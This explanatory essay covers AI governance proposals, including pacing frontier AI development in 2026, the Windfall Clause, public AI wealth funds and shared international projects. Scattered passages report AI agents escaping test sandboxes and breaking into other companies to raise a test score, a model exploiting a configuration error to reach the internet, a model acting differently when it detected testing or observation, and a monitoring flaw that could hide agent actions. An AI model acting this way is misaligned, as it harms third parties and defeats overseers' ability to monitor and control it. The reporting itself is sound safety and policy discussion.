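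In his later work, Greenblatt treats political will as something that can partly change. He helped write AI 2040, and under the Plan C roadmap the company should use its AI to move the world towards Plans A and B. For example, the AI could develop better ways to verify agreements or demonstrate dangers that governments had not taken seriously. Most of the research that makes a handoff safer would also be useful under a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* invites others to write scenarios for plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out.

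Greenblatt's numbers allow a rough comparison between making Plan A more likely and making Plan D safer. He puts the risk at 45% under Plan D and 19% under Plan A, so raising the chance of A instead of D by four percentage points would lower the overall risk by about one point. If Plan D were nearly certain to happen, a safety team would achieve about the same by reducing the risk under it from 45% to 44%. The choice between the two kinds of work therefore depends on which result a particular person is more likely to achieve.

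The comparison leaves out sudden changes. *Introducing Plan A* cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. This is a reason to draft a treaty before anyone wants it. But if the crisis is an AI caught deceiving its developers, as in AI 2027, the company will need to know within days what to do, and governments will probably still be arguing about the treaty.

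## Pacing the frontier: what companies and governments did in 2026

Greenblatt's Plan C works only if a leading company is willing to give up part of its lead. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said the industry should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work. They call this "pacing", which means letting AI improve only as fast as safety work can keep up.

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. The agents broke into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that companies might have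 to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself.

A week later, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and rules for slowing automated AI research in case that becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

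OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it predicted that AI research may one day speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, see three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good protection. They are unsure about all three, but they want the government to begin with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved small. Supporting the letter required very little of a company, since it could ask for the option to slow down without promising to use it.

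### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September. After two years of arguing that an alliance of democracies should stay ahead, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

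He saw this as a failure of more than one company. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which can overlap:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way.
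- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid some of these agreements, so governments would have to help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first of Amodei's three steps to pace AI development. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei still wants to keep chips from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards while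 laws are being written, because legislation is slow.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and compares safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. His reasoning is close to Bostrom's for pausing late, although Amodei wants to slow down before AGI and Bostrom would wait until after it.

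Altman agreed within days and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators access. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis supported the plan too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, xAI's head, Elon Musk, endorsed it but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public.

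Musk's reservation defeats much of the plan's purpose, because an intelligence explosion would happen inside the companies, and withholding a finished model from customers would do little to delay it. Withholding a model does protect the public from misuse, but it also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the companies have.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the plan. He told AI companies to police themselves without waiting for permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei.

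### What the companies stopped

The companies had already weakened their written promises. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's safety framework has had a similar clause since 2025, which lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

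Each clause is reasonable for one company acting alone, because pausing while level with a careless rival would put the rival ahead. But together the clauses make a pause unlikely. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if none of them counts a few months as a significant lead, none will have to pause.

Even so, both companies did stop some things.

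| Company | What it held back | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Longer than the two-week pause |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
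| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks successfully.

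OpenAI said it used the August pause to strengthen its research environments and its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued throughout.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

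Outsiders cannot easily tell whether 11 days was enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

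Rivals do not seem to have gained much from OpenAI's pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during it, on 22 September, but must have done most of the work earlier, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says that the last of them leads an index of coding agents. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The effects of a training pause may appear only months later, as delayed or weaker models, so these releases are not conclusive.

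### Why they stopped

OpenAI had strong business reasons for its pauses. Its agents had broken into other companies' computers, and it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Even a company unconcerned about superintelligence would want to fix that. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September is less reassuring, because safety testers had said they could not determine whether the model was safe. According to Rodriguez, they found that about half the time, the model could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading.

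Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says no security incident or specific concern caused it. The company raised its standards for the next model and put off pretraining to meet them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security, and more than 100 others are following. These moves are useful evidence of intent, since those people could have been making the models more capable.

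But better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Freedom Bunker notes that the company had already told investors in October, before its stock-market listing, that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month to guard its models against theft. Some critics think Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether security concerns or a missed schedule caused the delay.

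The delay does not seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will punish any slowdown.

Amodei calls a six-week delay to pretraining substantial, because American companies are close together and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead, but it is small compared with the year or two he hopes to gain. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, the company would have to stop improving them for six months of every year to return to its earlier average pace. Anthropic also continues other work on its models while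 pretraining is on hold.

Companies have shown that they will accept delays of a few weeks, especially when they can also use the time to fix a problem that could cost them money. None has yet had to choose between pausing and keeping first place, so the year's events are little evidence of what they would do in that situation. It is also unclear how much faster they would have moved without the public alarm after the Hugging Face attack.

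### A speed limit in law

Amodei seems to accept that voluntary delays will not be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he outlines a law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks before training a powerful model, submit to outside testing, admit embedded evaluators, and wait before using a new model to help build its successor. The government could also block models that pass certain levels of ability if safety and security have not improved to match. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives the proposed waiting period as 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to new frontier models, except for safety research.

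The wait is the most original part of the proposal. Suppose a company takes four months to build each model, and each model helps to build the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen each round from four months to about seven. If AI later cut the building time to one month, the wait would lengthen each round from one month to about four. The faster self-improvement becomes, the more the rule slows it, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen a one-month round only to about six weeks.

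The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait. A company could also improve its models in many small steps and claim that no step produces a new model, much as MIRI expects states to approach the threshold for sabotage. The exception for safety research creates another loophole, since a better way of training a model to be honest may also make it more capable.

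In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but doubts that it would constrain companies in practice. He thinks a company could satisfy a legal duty to assess risks with a document written only for the regulator. He also says that the evaluators now working inside AI companies do not have the full access of employees, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. METR had the same problem when Anthropic redacted its evidence. Without that access, the first of Amodei's steps cannot let companies and governments trust one another's promises, which the other two steps require.

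Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that the first reason no longer applies if every country pauses together, and wants Amodei to say whether he would accept a pause on those terms. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could not build AI safely.

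Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more than pacing and have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Noahpinion, the draft Sanders was preparing in September included 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it.

### The case against slowing

Many opponents think the people asking for a slowdown would profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay. He does not want the industry to regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries instead that rules only companies with large legal departments can follow would let the leaders shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei, who writes at length about aligning AI, does not discuss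 aligning the officials who could switch it off.

This suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that the rules are wrong. A speed limit would restrict the leading company most, because companies further behind could keep advancing until they caught up. The costs of testing and inspection fit Le Pogam's fear better, though the proposed law covers only developers of the most powerful models, who are already very rich.

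A second argument concerns the people faster AI would help. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion, asks what cancer cures we would lose to an 18-month pause. If faster AI would have saved even 1% of the 62 million people who die each year, a pause of that length would mean more than 900,000 additional deaths. Amodei takes this argument seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Rodriguez replies that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could still use the present ones, which scientists have barely begun to exploit. The dispute is over how much medical progress depends on better models and how much on laboratories, trials and time.

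Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wants governments to regulate actual harm instead of hypothetical dangers, and he thinks AI companies are mainly responsible for the safety of what they build. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argues that if Amodei believes AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Supporters of Huang's approach would rely on the courts to make companies pay for the damage they cause. Amodei wants to keep that liability but thinks it is not enough. He is right about the worst cases, because nobody can sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts, and no company could pay for one that killed millions.

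Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, prefers pacing to a pause but raises a practical objection to it. He argues that nobody can measure the frontier, so nobody can say how fast it is moving. The wide range in METR's estimate for Anthropic supports his point about measurement. A regulator could more easily enforce a fixed waiting period than a limit on the rate of progress.

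### Washington, Beijing and the G20

Within three days of Amodei's first essay, Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In May, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), Bessent had said that the two countries could set up a protocol on AI safety only because the United States was ahead. A Commerce Department analysis from about the same time put a leading Chinese model eight months behind.

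The administration has nevertheless acted when it saw an immediate danger. In June it temporarily halted two of Anthropic's models on safety grounds. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the administration's term for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord as similar to his first step. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it adds little pressure on a company that would rather not slow down.

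The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other. Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI, and both are far from the treaty that Plan A would require.

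China has little reason to trust the offer to slow down together. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper has grounds for saying so, because besides the existing controls, Amodei supports three bills in Congress (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) that would help to restrain China. Chinese companies have not slowed down either, and have released new models almost every month this year. On one index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scores 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra.

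The New Indian Express compares this with a formal model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leading country pauses while the trailing country races to overtake it. The leader can escape this outcome if the trailing country comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not by cutting off that country's chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing could do more to bring about a joint slowdown than new export controls would. But chip controls might still give the United States a long enough lead to slow down alone, which is the role Amodei gives them.

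Verification is a further obstacle. Amodei takes his idea of an international speed limit from the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped Soviet and American missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but they cannot show what a data centre is computing, which is also a problem for MAIM. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. A first agreement on AI might likewise have to cover only what inspectors can check, such as the largest clusters of chips.

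The one text that the American and Chinese governments have both accepted supports light regulation. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, ministers from every member, including China and Russia, backed the American "Carolina Principles", according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The principles advise governments to write separate rules for each sector, work closely with companies when assessing technology and avoid creating new regulators. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, warned at the meeting about attacks by uncontrolled models, and Altman and Hassabis called for international standards and oversight.

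Amodei's law would need an agency able to block a model or extend its waiting period. The principles would allow a government to give that job to an existing body, but would discourage it from building a specialised one. The G20's leaders are due to consider the principles for formal adoption this year. The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

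## Sharing the gains and the ownership

Slowing down would give people more time to prepare for superintelligence, but would not settle who owns it. If nothing changes, the profits will go to the shareholders of a few companies and most of the taxes to one or two governments. Several proposals would spread the gains further by sharing money, access to the technology or power over it. Some of their supporters also hope that a country sure of a good share of the gains would have less reason to race for all of them.

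### Why the promise has to come early

Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows when advanced AI will arrive or who will build it. Most people also gain less from an extra dollar as they get richer. Almost everyone would therefore do well to agree now that whoever builds advanced AI will share the gains, much as homeowners do well to insure against fire.

This reason to share gets weaker as it becomes clearer who will win. Suppose two countries compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing. Each values wealth at its square root, so the whole prize is worth 10. If their chances are even, racing is worth 5 to each and an equal split is worth about 7, so both gain by agreeing to share. If one country has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 9 to it, the same as a certain 81, so it will give up at most 19 of the 100. At 99% it will give up only about 2, and once it has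 won it has no selfish reason to give up anything.

A deal made afterwards might not be fair either. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anybody into almost any agreement. If the winner had one, the losers' consent would mean very little.

The main danger in a very rich world is an owner who gives nothing. The winner might still be generous, but an early promise to share could at least secure a minimum for everyone else.

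### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, proposes the best-known promise of this kind, a contract in which an AI company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Profits are measured relative to world output, because a sum that looks huge today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

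| Yearly profits as a share of world output | Share of those profits the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profits. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1% bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket.

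Signing would have cost a company little in 2019. "The Windfall Clause" assumed that a company then had a 1% chance of earning these profits from 2060 onwards, and discounted future payments by 10% a year. This put the cost of the promise at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. If a company instead had a 20% chance of earning the same profits within five years, the same method would put the cost at about $576 billion, nearly 900 times as much.

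The promise might also become harder to defend in court. American directors must act in their company's interest, and judges consider a decision's likely cost when it was made. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which brought him more than $5 billion but were worth far less when he received them. By the same reasoning, a company that already expects a windfall would need a much stronger justification for giving it away.

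A company might sign to win goodwill, attract researchers or make governments less likely to seize its assets. Union Minière, a Belgian mining company, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing seizure, it offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

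But investors may prefer a company that has not signed, and that company might then win the race. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could promise shares instead of cash, and give new investors first claim on the profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study the clause as a way to reduce the pressure on companies to release AI before it is safe. They say it can work only if companies have a reason to join and believe that the other signatories will pay.

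### Getting the winner to pay

O'Keefe and colleagues have answers to the obvious ways of avoiding payment. The contract could cover subsidiaries, so moving profits between them would achieve nothing. A company could not lawfully pay everything to its shareholders first, because it would have to allow for the debt. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit.

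The last answer works only if the sale price is high enough. With the same figures for 2060, a company that sold an unfinished system for $1 trillion would owe about $7 billion. The buyer could earn $5 trillion a year from it and owe nothing.

A company might also break the contract. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, argues that under English law this would usually be cheaper than paying. If the company broke its promise before the windfall arrived, a judge would have to estimate the chance of a windfall, and might dismiss that chance as too speculative and award very little. Even a company that expected to lose in court could save money by breaking the contract. If it owed $488 billion and had a 60% chance of having to pay in full, it would save about $195 billion on average, before legal fees.

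The post suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, though a company would want sceptics on it. As an alternative, the post suggests promising a special class of shares, which English courts are more willing to make a company hand over. The student also recommends paying an experienced barrister to check the analysis.

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike raised a broader worry in a critique that a reader later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He imagined a company with $11 trillion in yearly profits spending up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause, while the people who drafted it might have had $10 million. He doubted that any court had ever dealt with such an unequal contest.

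Leike's figures are too high for the brackets above. If the world economy were the size assumed in the 2060 example, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. A commenter also pointed out that extra lawyers eventually stop making much difference. Still, owing $1.7 trillion would give the company ample reason to look for every loophole, and it would have years to do it.

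A company that earned more than 1% of the world's output might also be able to bribe or threaten the officials who enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the organisations distributing the money should have access to any AI that would help the company in court. That could make a lawsuit fairer, but it would not help against a company that had stopped obeying the law.

The proposal leaves open who would decide where the money goes. The public might elect some of the decision-makers, or individuals might have the right to challenge them in court. Letting companies influence the spending would make them more willing to sign, but would give the winning company another source of power. The Future of Life Institute has been designing one alternative, a "Windfall Trust" in which everyone born on Earth would own a share. Equal payments would leave officials with fewer decisions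 to abuse, though rich people would receive as much as poor people.

### OpenAI's profit cap

No AI company is publicly known to have signed the Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest with its own rule, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The nonprofit that controlled the company was to receive the rest.

The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes how the rule ended. Microsoft had invested $1 billion under the cap and later increased that to more than $13 billion. In late 2024, other investors provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company with no limit on profits. OpenAI agreed on the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares.

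OpenAI abandoned the cap long before any investor came near it. This supports the argument that promises become harder to keep as the prize gets closer, but also shows that an early promise is not enough. The company needed new money, and the people who would have benefited from the cap had no contract to enforce. Under the Windfall Clause, an outside organisation could at least sue to enforce the promise.

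### Taxes, incomes and public funds

Taxes are harder to escape than a voluntary contract because governments can force companies to pay. *Democratising AI* (2023) reports a concern that taxes might not be enough if a few AI laboratories monopolised the profits. Taxes also mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a fair worldwide tax replace their clause, but they doubt that governments could agree on such a tax soon.

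In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes first trying to slow job losses. Employers would get tax breaks for keeping staff, and insurance would top up the wages of people who had to take worse-paid work. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could pay a basic income from taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. They could also set up "universal capital accounts", which would give everyone some investments. Plan A's citizen's dividend has the same purpose as the basic income but would be vastly larger.

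A tax-funded income lasts only as long as politicians keep voting for it, whereas an investment account belongs to its owner. This security matters more once people can no longer threaten to strike. But anyone who sold their investments in a bad year would lose their share of any later gains, so the accounts might need limits on selling.

Others want the public to own part of the AI companies. In June 2026, Senator Sanders proposed a bill that would impose a 50% levy on them, paid in shares, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* quotes his argument that AI learned from books, songs, research and conversations that belong to everybody. He compares his proposed fund to those that Norway and Alaska built from oil. Norway's now holds over $390,000 per citizen, and Alaska's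 pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

Trump has talked about something similar. He said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss giving something back, and promised that "the public will become very rich".

OpenAI has proposed a smaller version. In April 2026 it published a policy paper in favour of a public fund. Libertatea's *OpenAI negociază cedarea unei participații de 5% către guvernul SUA*, citing the Financial Times's unnamed sources, reports that Altman has since suggested that the big American AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a fund like Alaska's. It is unclear whether the other companies would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

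Sanders's fund, with a 50% stake, would hold about $7 trillion, a figure the blogger Cameron (2026) cites in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. That is about $20,600 per American, and paying out 4% a year would give each American about $820 annually. A fund with a 5% stake in the same companies would pay about $80. If superintelligence made the companies 50 times as valuable, the annual payments would rise to roughly $41,000 and $4,100 without anyone making a new promise. People outside the United States would get nothing from either fund.

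A fund that already owns its shares avoids most of the legal problems of the Windfall Clause, because nobody has to collect a debt from the winning company. But the shares may be worth much less than the public hopes. Prospect notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit while spending enormous sums on computers. Cameron objects to the comparison with Norway because technology companies are too different from the oil industry.

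Sanders's fund would also give the public some influence over how the companies are run, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. Critics fear that this would distort markets and discourage innovation. Public ownership could also make a slowdown less likely, because a government that owned half of every AI company would lose money whenever it told them to pause, as would voters who received dividends.

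### Open shares or a joint project

Bostrom's 2025 paper on "Open Global Investment" proposes letting people worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The companies would stay in the private sector, and their governments would regulate them and protect foreign shareholders. The proposal needs no treaty or new world institution, which is an advantage if AGI is close. Part of it already exists, since investors in many countries can buy shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet.

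People need money to buy shares, so the poorest might own nothing while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Pension funds and governments could buy shares on people's behalf, but rich countries could buy far more. Whoever owned the shares, the host government could still tax the profits, take over the company or cancel the shares of foreigners it regarded as enemies.

A joint project would give other governments more control. The research group Forethought has examined Intelsat, an international consortium set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, as a model for building AGI. Member countries paid for Intelsat together and held shares that depended largely on how much they used it and determined their votes. The United States started with about 61%, so it could lead the project while its partners had a real stake. Its share fell as more countries joined.

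An AGI project like this might suit the United States better than an equal partnership. Its partners could contribute things it needs, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, and would receive profits, access to the AI and votes in return. They would also see more of the work from inside, which could make it harder for one government to misuse the system in secret.

A satellite network is useful to its owners only if other countries connect to it, which gave the United States a strong reason to share Intelsat. A superintelligence, however, could be useful to a country that shared it with nobody. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An American-led AGI project might likewise attract allies but leave out China, the country most likely to race.

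### Money, access and power

These proposals share different things, and some share much less than they seem to.

| Proposal | Money | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Potentially everyone, if profits are extreme | None | None, since any shares given away would carry no votes |
| Sanders's fund | Americans | None | The US government gets a say in the companies |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who can buy shares | None beyond that of ordinary customers | Shareholders, if their shares carry votes |
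| Intelsat-style project | Member countries | Member countries | Member countries, by size of share |
| Amodei's coalition of democracies | Members, through trade and faster growth | Members share chips | Each country controls only its own affairs |

Money is the easiest thing to share, because the winner can give a lot of it away and remain in charge. O'Keefe and colleagues say that their clause does not address who should control advanced AI. People could receive a generous income from it and still have no way to object if the owner later changed the terms.

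A country may have access to a model that runs in someone else's data centre, but the owner can cut off that access at any moment. It may instead have its own copy of the model and the chips to run it. Nobody can take back a copy, but a country that gives one to its rival also gives up much of its lead.

Sharing power means giving others votes, vetoes or a way to switch the system off. This offers the best protection against a small group seizing control, but power is also what a leading country would least like to give up. Bostrom and colleagues think that ordinary people want power mainly over their own lives, and that most would rather be certain of that than have a 10% chance of ruling ten people and a 90% chance of no control even over their own lives. A guarantee of basic rights might therefore satisfy most individuals, though probably not a government that sees itself as a great power.

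### When a share would persuade a rival

A state that expects to lose and mainly wants wealth does not need to trust its rival very much. In the example of the two countries, the trailing country has a 10% chance of winning, so racing is worth only 1 to it. If the leader offers 19 of the 100, that is worth about 4.4, so the trailing country should accept if it sees at least a 23% chance that the leader will pay. If the leader offers only 5, the trailing country needs to be about 45% sure.

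A state that fears for its independence is much harder to persuade to hold back. Suppose the trailing country values being able to defend itself at 10. Racing also gives it a 50% chance of staying strong enough to do so, while holding back leaves it at the leader's mercy. Racing is now worth 6, and even a guaranteed payment of 19 is not enough. The leader would also have to offer protection, such as a veto over dangerous projects or the ability to shut them down.

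Sharing is therefore more likely to persuade middle-sized countries than China. Britain, Japan and Brazil have little chance of building superintelligence first, so almost any firm offer is better for them than racing. Amodei's coalition seems designed for countries like these. Besides chips and protection, members would get help with economic shocks and could approve one another's AI-designed drugs more quickly. He wants the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out to grow over time. To China's government, the offer looks more like a threat because it comes with a plan to contain China.

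Other countries may not believe even a good offer, because no court could make a country with superintelligence keep its word. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the five recognized nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, but more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. They had strong reasons, but the freeze showed every government that wealth held abroad is safe only while relations are good enough. China would have to assume the same about any shares it held in American AI companies.

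The best reason to believe the winner's promise to share its wealth is that keeping it might cost almost nothing. If superintelligence made the winner thousands of times richer, paying every foreigner a comfortable income would take a tiny part of its wealth, so it would gain little by refusing. That makes a modest promise easier to believe than an offer of half of everything. But it isn't a reason to expect that the winner would also leave other countries free to govern themselves.

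A leader can make its promise more believable by giving something up in advance. It could start paying before there is a windfall, as O'Keefe and colleagues recommend for companies, or build data centres in its partners' territory, as in Plan A. It could also hand over shares that partners hold in their own countries, although a company's home government could refuse to honour them. Data centres protect the trailing country best, because it can seize them if the leader stops paying, but that country could also use them to resume the race. The leader would therefore need to send inspectors or install chips that it could disable remotely, and the trailing country would worry about who controlled them.

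## Keeping later choices open

Countries could divide the gains from superintelligence fairly and still make serious mistakes, such as leaving too much power in a few hands or mistreating digital minds that can feel. Later generations have usually had a chance to correct such mistakes, but researchers at Forethought worry that advanced AI could remove that chance. They want people to put off the decisions that would be hardest to reverse, and to prepare now for those that cannot be delayed.

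### How a regime could become permanent

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider why past regimes fell and argue that AGI could protect a future regime against each cause.

| What has ended regimes | What AGI could change |
|---|---|
| Invasion or influence from abroad | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
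| A leader's death, and a successor with other views | AI systems do not age, and better medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology that favours new values | One group could be so dominant that no invention would let another overtake it |
| Coups and revolts | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and officials |

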